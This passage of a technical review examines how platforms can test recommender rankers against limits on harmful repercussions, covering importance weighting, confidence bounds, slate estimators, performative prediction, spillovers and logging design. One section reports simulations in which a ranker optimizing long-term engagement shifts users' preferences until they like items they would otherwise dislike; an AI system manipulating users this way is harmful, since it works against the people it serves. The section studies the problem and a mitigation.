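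If the old model had shown the calm post to only 1% of users, the average squared weight would be about 36, and 1,000 records would be worth only 28. Weber and colleagues argue that high variance is not a problem for THEIA in practice, because models that differ a lot from the old one produce large weights, which widen the margins and make those models fail the test. They report no such problems in their experiments, even with little data.

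This argument works only if the large weights appear in the test records. Suppose the old model showed the calm post to 1% of users, and the calm post was no better than the heated one, so that half of users go on to extremist content after either. The new model's true average is then 0.50, and the test should reject it. But among 150 test records, there is a 47% chance that no user both saw the calm post and later had contact with extremist content. The weighted outcomes would then all be 0 or about 0.4, with an average of about 0.20 and a narrow margin, and the t bound would be about 0.23. The test would therefore approve the model in 47% of cases, above the 5% maximum set by δ.

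The t bound is exact only if the average of the weighted outcomes follows a normal distribution. Weber and colleagues note in the ELF paper that this is a reasonable approximation when there are enough records. The number needed depends on how rare and how large the biggest weights are. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this problem because it uses the largest possible weight, whether or not that weight appears in the data. But if that weight is 60, it would need about 840,000 test records to approve a model with an average of 0.32.

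THEIA works with any confidence bound for an average, including some between these two. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses one that combines the measured variance with a correction for the range that shrinks quickly as records accumulate. In the worked example, an upper bound of this kind would reach the limit at about 950 test records without assuming a normal distribution. For a platform with millions of users, the difference between 150 and 950 records hardly matters, so there is little reason to rely on the t bound when some weights are large. The difference may matter for small groups, or when each measurement requires a survey.

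### The foster care and lending experiments

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on two prediction tasks. The first is the job prediction for young people leaving foster care in the United States, based on five features. The repercussion represents how they fare afterwards, assuming that a favourable prediction might lead to financial aid. The second is predicting which of 250,000 loan applicants will fall more than 90 days behind on a payment, and the repercussion represents the applicant's later financial well-being.

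Each experiment had two limits, one for each of two racial groups (foster care) or two age groups (lending), with the old model's averages as the thresholds. The allowed failure probability was 10% for each limit, and THEIA used the t bound throughout. The team repeated each experiment 500 times and checked the returned models on a much larger dataset.

Every model that THEIA returned met both limits. The comparison methods were ordinary logistic regression and three fairness methods (Fairlearn, Fairness Constraints and an earlier group of Seldonian algorithms), which together enforced five standard criteria such as demographic parity and equal opportunity. Some of the comparison methods always broke both limits, and the rest broke one but met the other at least some of the time.

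| | Foster care | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| First models returned at | 3.1% of the data | 0.1% of the data (about 250 records) |
| Models returned reliably at | 12.5% of the data (90% of trials) | 0.4% of the data (about 1,000 records; all trials) |
| Accuracy compared with the other methods | Slightly lower with little data, equal with more | Equal or higher |

According to a footnote in the paper, the first foster care models appeared at about 1.5% of the data instead of 3.1%. In the ELF paper, which used the same task, ELF returned nothing with fewer than 1,000 records and returned a model in 91% of trials with 4,096. Its accuracy with 1,000 records was 83%, while the other methods were above 90%, so a limit can reduce accuracy considerably when data are scarce. In both papers, the returned model also had to be at least 75% accurate.

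The absence of failures is encouraging, but it also suggests that THEIA was stricter than necessary, since a 10% failure probability would have allowed about 50 failures in 500 trials. One likely reason is the doubled margin in the search, which keeps most borderline models from reaching the test.

The failures of the other methods are less informative, because none of them was built to limit repercussions. Weber and colleagues say that no existing method could serve as a direct comparison, which seems right. It would have been more useful to compare THEIA with a version that skips the held-out test, or one that uses the plain estimate instead of the bound, because this would have shown how often the extra caution prevents a failure.

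A bigger weakness is that the repercussions came from formulas. For the foster care task, the formula was

R = −[α · Ŷ + (1 − α) · noise],

where Ŷ is 1 if the model predicts a job and 0 otherwise. The noise is a random number whose average and spread depend on the person's race, and α sets how strongly the prediction affects the repercussion. In the main experiment, α was 0.9.

Since the noise doesn't depend on the prediction, a model's average repercussion in each group depends only on how often it predicts a job. The limit therefore only requires the new model to predict a job at least as often as the old one did in each group. This is one of the rate constraints from the previous section, and an engineer who knew the formula could check it by counting predictions. THEIA wasn't given the formula, so the experiment tests whether it can enforce a limit from records alone. But a favourable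 prediction helped everyone equally, whether or not it was correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well THEIA works when the same decision helps some people and harms others, as showing a post in a feed might.

The lending formula was more demanding because the benefit of extra income shrank as income rose, and the relationship between predictions and repercussions changed between the old model's deployment and the search for a new one. THEIA's models still met both limits, which is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover such changes. As the ELF paper says, it holds only if the world stays the same between data collection and deployment. A different change could have caused the models to fail.

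Weber and colleagues also varied α, which controls how much predictions matter. THEIA's models met both limits at every setting, but it returned models less often as α approached zero. In the formula, a smaller α reduces the effect of predictions and increases the noise, so confirming an improvement takes more records. Suppose a new model predicts a job for 60% of a group instead of 50%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.9, the average repercussion improves by 0.09, and about 40 records from the new model would be enough to confirm an improvement with 90% confidence. With α = 0.1, the improvement is only 0.01 and the noise is much larger, so it would take about 13,000 records. Importance weights would increase both numbers.

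This matters for feeds, where the effects measured in field experiments are mostly small compared with the differences between users. If a ranker has little influence on an outcome, a test can't easily distinguish a good model from a bad one, and "No Solution Found" will be common. Neither experiment used data from a feed.

### Thresholds from the same data, and several limits at once

In both experiments, Weber and colleagues calculated τ from all the records, including those in the test. The proof treats τ as a fixed number, so the test ignores the error in this estimate. A model could therefore pass because the estimate of the old model's average happened to be too high.

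There is a simple way around this. Instead of comparing a weighted average with an estimated threshold, the platform can calculate

(importance weight − 1) · R

for each test record. The expected value of this quantity is the new model's average repercussion minus the old model's, so the platform can bound the difference directly and needs no threshold. In the worked example, the difference is −0.12 and the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.50. The t bound would confirm an improvement with about 50 test records, compared with about 70 for the method that treats the old average as exact. So here the more rigorous test also needs less data.

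With several limits, THEIA calculates a bound for each and returns a model only if all of them pass. The theorem gives each limit its own failure probability. If two limits have a failure probability of 10% each, the chance that THEIA returns a model that breaks at least one of them is still at most 10%. A candidate that breaks a limit is returned only if the test for that limit wrongly passes it, which happens at most 10% of the time, however many other tests there are. The theorem alone would allow the two probabilities to add up to 20%.

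The chance of rejecting a good model grows with the number of tests. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten tests on separate groups, it passes all ten only 60% of the time. Small groups make this worse because they have fewer records and wider margins. Weber and colleagues regard the refusal to return a model in such cases as a safeguard, since it stops the algorithm from favouring groups with plenty of data at the expense of others. That is reasonable, but a failed test on one small group can block an update that would have helped everyone, including that group's members.

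The chance of at least one failure grows with repeated testing. A platform that tests one new model a month with δ = 0.05 has up to a 46% chance of deploying at least one bad model within a year, if the tests are independent. It could reduce this chance by choosing a smaller δ for each test, but it would need more records. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the number of records needed by about 2.5 with the t bound and about 1.8 with Hoeffding's inequality.

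### New items and staged deployment

New posts violate the overlap condition because the old model never showed them. Kiyohara and colleagues studied a version of this problem with a method they call Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG). They set a minimum for the reward, such as how often users like what they see, whereas a repercussion constraint sets a maximum for harm. The reward had to be at least 95% of the old policy's.

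Safe OPG trains a policy on half of the records and uses the other half to calculate a lower bound on the policy's reward. The method gives more weight to a term that makes the policy imitate the old policy's successful choices if the bound is too low, and less if it is high enough. Kiyohara and colleagues built a simulation from about a million film ratings. The old policy could recommend 800 films, and another 200 were new. They tested seven old policies, ranging from worse than random to nearly optimal, with 30 runs for each.

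Safe OPG met the requirement in all 210 runs. A standard method that relied on predicted rewards broke it in all 30 runs for each of the two best old policies, because it overestimated the rewards of new films. A more conservative version of that method broke it in more than half of the runs for two of the bad old policies. Training a policy first and then checking it with a plain estimate was not enough either. Checks based on predicted rewards passed every unsafe policy, and checks based on importance-weighted estimates passed 10% or 32% of them, depending on the training method. This is good evidence for using a confidence bound, even when the check uses 50,000 records.

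Safe OPG's theoretical guarantee is weaker than THEIA's, though. The lower bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the records used to calculate the bound. But Safe OPG uses those records to adjust the policy at each of its 10,000 training steps, so the two are not fully independent. It also always returns a policy, with no final test on untouched data.

Its main practical drawback was that it rarely recommended new films, even when the old policy was much worse than random. New films don't appear in the old records, so recommending one adds nothing to the estimated reward. The one exception was a moderately bad old policy, for which new films made up more than a tenth of recommendations in 28 of 30 runs.

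With a limit on harm, the same gap in the data instead makes a model look safer, because a new post adds nothing to the estimated repercussion. A model that shows only new posts would appear to cause no harm, so a platform can't apply this approach to repercussions by just reversing the inequality. If R is 0 or 1, it can count good outcomes (1 − R) instead and require that at least 60% of users have one, which is the same as limiting the average repercussion to 0.40. Each new post then counts as harmful until there is evidence about it. This protection requires more data. In the worked example, the t bound would need about 460 test records instead of 150.

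To make Safe OPG less cautious, Kiyohara and colleagues propose deploying a series of policies, usually two to five. The first has to pass the usual test. After that, the requirement applies to the average over all deployments so far, so if one policy does better than required, later policies can explore more. Suppose the minimum is 95% of the old policy's reward and the first policy achieves 105%. The second can then fall to 85%, because the average of the two would still be 95%.

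This worked fairly well in the film simulation. With an old policy that chose films at random, new films made up more than a tenth of recommendations in 29 of 30 runs with five deployments, compared with 1 of 30 with a single deployment. But there were 5 violations in 210 runs, all when the old policy was already good. Even then, the worst new policy earned 93.6% of the old policy's reward, compared with 68.4% for the worst policy from the standard method.

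In a second test, Kiyohara and colleagues turned a dataset of labelled documents into a recommendation task with 10,000 items, 2,000 of them new. Over five deployments, their method raised the share of new items shown from 9.1% to 10.8% when the old policy was poor, and from 1.1% to 2.4% when it was nearly optimal. In the nearly optimal case, 2 of 30 runs broke the requirement. A much simpler method, which follows the old policy 95% of the time and otherwise picks a random new item, never broke it. With the nearly optimal old policy, the simpler method also showed more than twice as many new items as their method.

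Averaging over deployments makes sense for rewards but is hard to defend for harm. If the limit is 0.40 and the first model averages 0.32, the second could average up to 0.48. Its users would be worse off than the limit allows, and the lower harm to earlier users does not help them. A platform can avoid this by applying the limit to each deployment separately and showing new posts to a small random share of users. If R is 0 or 1 and a model averages 0.32, replacing a random 5% of its choices with new posts can raise the average to at most 0.354. The records from that stage would include the new posts and the probability of showing each one, so the next model could use those posts and go through the ordinary test.

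## When does the constraint fail to describe a real feed?

THEIA's guarantee covers one output per user, when neither the model nor the population changes. A real feed shows dozens of posts at once, and its ranker retrains on users' reactions. Its users change over months of scrolling and influence one another. Some of these differences only increase the data a platform needs, while others make the estimate wrong however much data it has.

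### Many posts at once

In the worked example, the old model shows the heated post with probability 0.8, the new one with probability 0.4, and the squared importance weights average 2. If both models fill ten slots this way, each independently, the weight of the whole list is the product of ten weights. The squared weights then average 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a million records from the old model are worth about as much as 1,000 from the new one. For a feed of 35 posts, like X's, the squared weights average about 34 billion.

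Overlap still technically holds, since the old model could produce any list. But in a 35-post feed, the new model would show at least 21 calm posts more than half the time, while the old model does so about once in four million feeds. Records from a million users would probably contain no such feed. The estimate would then leave out more than half of the new model's feeds and make the new model look much safer than it is.

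*Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (2016) points out that any method that handles large slates (lists of items shown together) has to assume something about users or the outcome. One common assumption is that only some of the posts affect how a user reacts at a given position. The weight for that position then compares only how likely the two models are to show those posts. Iguchi and Kishimoto (2026) tested several such estimators on simulated lists of eight items, with 32,000 records, in *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior*. In the table, variance is random error that shrinks with more records, and bias is error that more records don't remove.

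| Estimator | Posts that may affect the reaction at a position | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance weights | The whole list | 0.0001 | 1.42 |
| Independent | Only the post at that position | 7.84 | 0.0008 |
| Cascade | That post and the ones above it | 1.60 | 0.10 |
| Adaptive | A set that differs between users | 1.21 | 0.15 |
| Adaptive doubly robust | The same set, with a model that predicts the reaction | 0.006 | 0.10 |

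With the worked example's numbers, the squared weights average 2 at every position under the independent estimator. Under the cascade estimator, the average doubles with each position, from 2 for the top post to 1,024 for the tenth.

The independent estimator is the most dangerous choice for checking a limit. A confidence bound allows for random error but not for bias, so this estimator would give a very narrow margin around a wrong number. A model could then pass the test comfortably while breaking the limit.

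*Off-Policy Evaluation of Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Kiyohara, 2023) introduced the adaptive estimator and showed that it can be unbiased however users behave, but only if we know which posts affect each reaction. Iguchi and Kishimoto had to learn this from the data, and the estimator's squared bias was no smaller with 32,000 records than with 1,000. Their version predicts each reaction and uses the weights only to correct errors in the prediction. It was the most accurate at every list length, but its total error rose from 0.016 for lists of four items to 6.6 for lists of fourteen, and they have not tried it on real logs.

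All of these estimators need a separate reaction for each position. A click belongs to a post, but later contact with extremist content belongs to the user, who may have seen hundreds of posts by then. For outcomes of a whole page, the 2016 paper proposes the pseudoinverse estimator, which treats the expected outcome as a sum of contributions, one from each slot. If the old model fills the slots independently, the weight of a list becomes

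1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + … + (wₖ − 1),

where w₁ to wₖ are the weights of the individual slots. The squared weights now average 11 for ten slots instead of 1,024, and 36 for 35 slots instead of 34 billion. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendations* (2023) uses a similar assumption to estimate the whole distribution of an outcome, which a limit on the worst-affected users would require.

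The saving depends entirely on the posts' effects being additive. Suppose a feed has two slots and users go on to extremist content only if both posts are heated. The true average repercussion under the new model is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But each heated post has a weight of 0.5, so a list of two heated posts gets weight 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the estimated repercussion is zero. If one heated post were enough, the estimate would be 0.80 and the true value 0.64. Nobody knows which pattern is closer to how extremist content draws people in, so a platform shouldn't rely on this estimator alone.

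*Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) simplifies the list by treating the same posts in a different order as the same output. The computation it needs still grows exponentially with the length of the list, and the simplification fails if order affects users. *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (2026) relaxes the pseudoinverse estimator's assumption and uses the features of new items to learn about them, but it is designed to train a policy rather than evaluate one.

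A real ranker also chooses among thousands of posts, whereas the worked example has two. *Efficient Offline Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* (2026) describes a method called POTEC that sorts items into clusters, applies importance weights to the clusters and picks an item within a cluster using predicted rewards. Its success depends on finding useful clusters. For a repercussion, the posts in each cluster would need to be about equally harmful, and a platform that already knew how to group posts that way would have much less need for the test.

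The most dependable remedy is to change the ranker in small steps. In simulations with lists of 25 items, *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (2026) found that a weighted estimator did well when two rankers made similar choices, but its variance rose sharply as they diverged. If the new model in the worked example lowered the chance of a heated post only from 0.8 to 0.75, the squared weights would average 1.17 for ten slots and 1.72 for 35, and the estimate would need no assumption about how posts combine. But going from 0.8 to 0.4 would take eight such steps, each with its own chance of error, and users would see the more harmful feeds in the meantime.

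### A ranker that never varies

Small steps don't help if the old ranker always produces the same list from the same inputs. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues say in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) that large platforms often use such rankers because randomizing over so many items is inefficient and risky. In their toy example, three items can appear in six orders. The old ranker always uses one order, which the new ranker uses only 10% of the time. The other five never occur in the records, so ordinary importance weighting counts their outcomes as zero.

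As with new posts, this gap makes a harmful ranker look safer than it is. If half the users came to harm regardless of the order, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

Tanaka and colleagues avoid this problem by using the randomness in users' clicks. The old ranker puts the third item last, where the user clicks it 20% of the time. The new ranker would often put it higher, which would raise its click rate to 48%. Each recorded purchase that follows a click on this item therefore counts 48 / 20 = 2.4 times. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new ranker also has some chance of being clicked under the old one, and if what happens after a click depends only on the item clicked.

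Both conditions are plausible for a shop with a short list of products but much less so for a feed. The old ranker left most of the few thousand candidate posts out of the feed, so they had no chance of a click. Posts can also affect people who scroll past them without clicking. So a platform using the method still has to randomize some of its choices if it wants to enforce a limit on repercussions.

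### The ranker learns from its users

A ranker that keeps training on users' reactions soon follows a different policy from the one that passed the test. A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms may show how much this matters. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign to reduce late-night use, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Each user's boost ended once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

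Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group. In that group, 18.48% received at least one reminder, compared with 2.26% of the control group. The boost changed at most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations, yet late-night use in the boosted group was 14.75% higher during the campaign and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use was 2.18% higher during the campaign, and that increase lasted about six weeks.

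Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign must have caused the increase. Luo and colleagues infer that the ranker had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data showing that they liked it. The reminders drew a strong response, which would have led the ranker to update its estimate of these users' interests and keep recommending related videos after the campaign.

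Several findings fit this explanation. The mix of recommended videos changed and stayed that way for eight weeks. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity content in users' feeds before the campaign. Time spent on live streams, which this ranker doesn't select, did not change.

The share of celebrity videos rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share of games rose by almost 4% in both periods. This is odd if the ranker had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. The mix could also have changed because people were watching more at night, if the platform recommends more games then. Luo and colleagues argue against explanations such as novelty and advertising, but accept that the videos may have strengthened users' general attachment to the platform.

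Whatever the mechanism, a platform that counted reminders shown would have called the campaign a success. A platform could keep a tested limit meaningful by freezing the ranker between tests, but the ranker would then respond more slowly to new interests. It could also test every update as a new model, which takes more records and adds to the chance of an eventual failure. A limit on churn would at least restrict how far the ranker can drift between tests. If the learning explanation is right, leaving reactions to a safety campaign out of the training data should also help.

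### Users change over months

Even if a ranker is frozen, its effects on users can stop matching its test results. The proof behind the importance-weighted estimate assumes that the choice of model doesn't change which kinds of users arrive or how a given post affects them, but a ranker that runs for months can change both.

Suppose an old model shows the heated post to 40% of users, a new one would show it to 60%, and the threshold is 0.40. If, as usual, 50% of users go on to extremist content after a heated post and 20% after a calm one, the new model's estimated repercussion is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, so with enough records it passes. But if months of more heated feeds made users more susceptible, and the rate after a heated post rose to 60%, the average would be 0.44. The model would then exceed the threshold even though the estimate was correct on the day of the test.

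Researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the field to a 2020 paper by Perdomo et al. The field's central idea is a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The test checks the average repercussion on D(θ_old), but users need the limit to hold on D(θ_new).

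Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish two kinds of change. In a covariate shift, people's features change, but the relationship between features and outcomes stays the same. For example, a feed may lead users to follow more activist accounts. A platform can correct for this if it can forecast the new mix of features. In a concept shift, the relationship itself changes, as when heated posts become more harmful to the same kind of user. A platform can't estimate the size of this change from records that predate it.

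Platforms often respond to changing data by retraining. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining settles on a performatively stable model, which is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. Stability isn't evidence of safety, because if a ranker had made its users more likely to click heated posts, the data would confirm its predictions at every retraining. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. It is much harder to find, and its lower error doesn't mean it does less harm.

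The original theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed. The experiment on X contradicts this for feeds, because the algorithm's measured effect depended on which feed people had used before. Later work covers such cases by letting the new data depend on both the model and the previous data.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, use this version to ask how well a model trained on a sample will work in the whole population when people react to its predictions. In one example, a navigation app tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. They prove upper limits on the model's error that depend on the number of drivers in the sample and the share who changed route because of a prediction. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted and the population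 does the opposite.

German employment records from 1975 to 2017 illustrate the result. The model predicts long-term unemployment, and its predictions help decide who gets job training. As more people receive job training because of the predictions, the guarantee about the model's error in the wider population weakens. Retraining the model on a sample that has already reacted to it can improve the guarantee.

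If something similar holds for feeds, old records are least informative about the rankers that change users most, which are the ones a limit is meant to rule out. But these results are worst-case and concern prediction errors, so they don't show how large the problem is for repercussions.

Importance weights can in principle cover a user's whole sequence of recommendations. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues explain in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (2026) that the weights of the individual steps multiply. If a user sees one post a day and each day's squared weight averages 2, the squared weight for a month would average about a billion. Matveev and colleagues train their model with only some of the factors, which reduces the variance but introduces bias.

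A long trial is the better remedy for effects that build up over months. The platform keeps a small random group of users on the new ranker and measures their repercussions at the end. This exposes some people to a ranker that may be harmful, and the platform may want to replace the ranker by the time the results arrive.

### Users affect each other

The constraint assumes that a user's repercussion depends only on what that user was shown, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. When this assumption fails, individual records do not capture spillover, the effect on one user of what others saw. A trial on a small group still misses some of these effects, because the members' friends and the authors they read mostly continue to use the old ranker.

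In the earlier example, moving from 40% to 60% heated posts gave an estimated average repercussion of 0.38. Suppose people who see more heated posts also write more of them, so each rise of ten percentage points adds another 0.02 to everyone's repercussion. After a full launch, the average would be 0.42, above the threshold of 0.40. The old records couldn't show this because they all come from a period when 40% of users saw the heated post.

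Luo and colleagues describe two ways the ranker can spread an effect between groups of users. It trains on everyone's reactions, so what it learns from one group can change what it recommends to another. And if the boosted group watches a video more, the video becomes more popular and rises in other people's feeds. Both would make the control group more like the boosted one, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. They expect the spillover to be small, since only 10% of users were in the boosted group and the boost changed few recommendations.

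People also influence one another directly. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Eckles et al. (2016), in which encouragement from peers on Facebook raised posting by about 0.7% and later engagement by 1% to 10%. These effects are modest, but so are many of ranking's effects on attitudes.

Spillovers affect the confidence bound as well as the average. Hoeffding's inequality and the t bound assume independent records, but records from users who react to each other's posts are dependent. A thousand members of one online community may give much less information than a thousand unconnected people, so the usual margin would be too narrow.

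The standard remedy is to randomize whole communities or regions, so that most of a user's contacts have the same ranker. This captures much of the influence between friends, but it reduces the number of independent observations to roughly the number of groups. It captures less of how authors with a national audience respond, since they have little reason to change how they write when only one region has a new ranker.

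Another option is to model the spillover. Tabibian, Gomez and colleagues (2020), in *On the Design of Consequential Ranking Algorithms*, do this for sites such as Reddit, where everyone sees the same ranking. A post near the top collects more likes and comments, which then affect its later rank. Their method looks for rankings that minimize

total harm over time + λ · (distance from the original ranking),

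where harm might be the number of posts near the top that contain misinformation. In tests with Reddit data, the new rankings reduced misinformation and incivility without departing much from the original ones. But the method needs a model of how users respond, and it assumes that the next state of the site depends only on the current one. Tabibian and colleagues acknowledge that this may be only an approximation.

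### Modelling how preferences change

A platform could try to predict changes in users' preferences before it deploys a ranker. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a neural network on the lists users saw and the items they chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and a fixed rule turns these into a prediction of the next choice. The platform can then test a new ranker in a simulation. The ranker picks a list, the network and rule predict the user's choice, and the simulation adds both the list and the choice to the user's history before repeating the process.

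The platform then has to decide which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe" reference points rather than defining bad changes. These include the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a feed of random items. Their method rewards a ranker for choosing items that the user would also have liked with either set of preferences.

The test used simulated users. A ranker could make them more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, by shifting their preferences. The table uses three sets of preferences to measure how much users would value the items they chose. A negative value means they would dislike the items.

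| Ranker | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximizes long-term engagement, with the safe-shift terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ranker that planned for long-term engagement increased it by changing users until they liked things they would otherwise have disliked. The additional terms prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, a reduction Carroll and colleagues describe as slight.

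These figures assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated the rankers with the neural network instead, the estimated scores still put the rankers in the right order. But the long-term ranker's estimated score on the random-feed measure was +1.48, when its true score was −1.83, so a platform that required a score of at least zero would have approved it. The right order is enough to pick the best of several candidates, but enforcing a limit also requires accurate scores.

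Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show what can go wrong when a platform ignores change. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find such items elsewhere. If c is the probability that the user clicks a recommendation and h is the probability that an item found elsewhere is harmful, the probability of harm is (1 − c) · h. A platform that wants clicks and penalizes harm with weight λ maximizes

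c − λ(1 − c)h = (1 + λh) · c − λh.

If preferences are fixed, h is a constant, and the best policy is to maximize clicks whatever the value of λ. Replacing the penalty with a limit would not help, because the policy with the most clicks already has the least harm. If that policy breaks the limit, every other policy does too.

What people watch may change what they look for, so h depends on the recommendations. Chee and colleagues assume that each item a user chooses pulls their preferences towards similar items. They prove that an obvious method can then do arbitrarily badly. The method finds the best recommendations for the user's current preferences, works out how those would change the preferences, and repeats. It can fail because each round treats preferences as fixed and so ignores the penalty again.

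Chee and colleagues' own algorithm optimizes the recommendations and the resulting preferences together. They tested it with user profiles learned from real film ratings, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" in any category of its parental guide, such as violence. Compared with a policy that treated preferences as fixed, the algorithm raised the probability of a click on science fiction from 0.75 to 0.81 and lowered the probability of harm from 0.054 to 0.037. It did better on both measures in all five genres. But the simulated users followed the same model of preference change that the algorithm used, and the paper leaves open what happens if real users change differently, for example by tiring of what they have seen.

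This result is a stronger objection to calculating harm from fixed preferences than to measuring harm. If a platform records repercussions three months after a recommendation, the data already include any effects that changed preferences had in those months. They don't include changes that build up afterward or through many later feeds. Ignoring preference change therefore matters less when a limit covers a shorter period.

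A wrong model can give wrong estimates over any period, and more data of the same kind may not fix them. Doubly robust estimates, like the best estimator for ranked lists above, offer some protection because they use importance weights to correct the model's predictions. If the platform knows the old ranker's probabilities and overlap holds, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This can work for a short session, but over months the weights become too extreme to correct the model's errors.

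For long-term effects, it therefore makes sense to use a model of preference change to choose which ranker to try, and a long trial to decide whether to approve it. Carroll and colleagues found that a model with the wrong rule for how users choose predicts their choices less accurately, which a platform can check before the trial begins. The platform can then test the rest of the model by comparing the repercussions it forecast with those it measured in the trial.

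## What must be measured to enforce a limit?

To enforce a limit, a platform needs a record of each choice its ranker made, and it has to write most of that record at the moment of the choice. The four columns from the first section (features, label, prediction and repercussion) are a start, but a feed needs more. Besides the label, a record for one post might contain:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
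|---|---|---|
| Features the ranker used | Follows news accounts; 3 a.m. | Working out what a new model would have shown this user |
| Output | Heated post, first position | Linking the outcome to what the ranker chose |
| Probability of that output | 0.8 | Calculating the importance weight |
| Whether the user saw it | Yes, for four seconds | Telling posts that could have had an effect from posts the user never reached |
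| Later outcome and time window | One contact with extremist content within 90 days | Calculating the repercussion |
| Group | Under 18 | Checking a limit that protects a group |

Weber and colleagues assume the probability is known, because whoever wants the new model also trained the old one. But a frequently retrained ranker can't reproduce last month's probabilities, so the platform has to log each one at the time. It can check the log with little effort, because correct importance weights average about 1. In the worked example, 800 weights of 0.5 and 200 weights of 3 average exactly 1. If the ranker had shown the heated post to 900 of the 1,000 users while the log still recorded a probability of 0.8, the weights would average 0.75. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) reports that two similar consistency tests exposed faults in early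 versions of a search engine's log.

Records of what people saw are easy to lose. Stray and colleagues had planned to report how often users reacted to the posts they viewed, but a software fault had spoiled the Facebook viewing data from before September. A platform should use viewing data to help explain an effect, but not to choose which users to include in the comparison. How far people scroll depends partly on the ranker, so dropping everyone who stopped early would mean comparing different kinds of users under the two models.

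View data also show how exposure is spread across users. If 1% of all views are of extremist posts, those views could be spread evenly across all users or come entirely from 1% of users who see nothing else. Shiffman, in *Feed Ranking and Social Harms*, asks platforms to publish the overall share and the number of users who see one, two, three or more harmful posts in a fixed period. Shiffman also wants platforms to release large random samples of viewed public posts every day or week, so that outsiders can count for themselves.

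The time window has to be the same for everyone and long enough for the effect to appear. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants said that on social media, a ranking change can take around a month to reach half its long-run effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining gap halves every month, a two-week test captures just under 30% of the long-run effect and a three-month test captures 88%. Nobody has published such a figure for contact with extremist content.

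### Why the ranker has to randomize

A ranker that always shows its top-scored posts gives every other post a zero probability of being shown. This breaks the overlap condition, which importance weighting needs because it divides by that probability. Treating each position separately barely helps. In the three-item example from Tanaka and colleagues, a fixed ranking leaves six of the nine combinations of item and position unobserved.

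*KuaiRand* (2022) describes how the Chinese video app Kuaishou randomized some recommendations in its live feed. Each time the app recommended a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that it would replace one of them with a random video from a pool of 7,583. The published data cover 27,285 users and contain about 1.19 million random showings alongside 322 million ordinary recommendations, or roughly one in 270. Each video in the pool got about 156 random showings on average, which is enough to estimate the rate of a common reaction such as a click but far too few for a rare harm.

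The search engine used a gentler design on a small share of its users for a week in 2013. It always kept the top candidate and included each of the others with a probability that fell the further its score was below the top score. Users would hardly have noticed. But this design has a serious flaw for enforcing a limit on repercussions, because the top post may be the one that does the harm, and the log would contain no data on what happens without it.

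How much a platform loses by randomizing depends on what the randomization replaces. Suppose a ranker would otherwise show everyone the heated post, and 10% of users click only that post. The platform wants to evaluate a model that shows the heated post 40% of the time.

| Users who get the calm post at random | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | What 1,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 28 |
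| 5% | 0.5 | 136 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 500 |

In this case randomizing also reduces harm. If the ranker normally shows only the calm post, randomizing increases harm, because showing the heated one to 50 out of 1,000 users leads to about 15 more contacts with extremist content. A platform can keep posts it already considers dangerous out of the random pool. It then can't evaluate a model that would show them, but it has little reason to want such a model.

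Randomization has some benefits of its own. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) notes that when recommenders only exploit existing knowledge, the system and the user reinforce each other's choices. The benefit of breaking this loop is hard to measure directly, so the paper tracks an intermediate quantity, the body of content that the recommender draws on. A platform that counts only this week's lost clicks will therefore overstate the net loss from randomizing.

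### Testing whether the prediction matters at all

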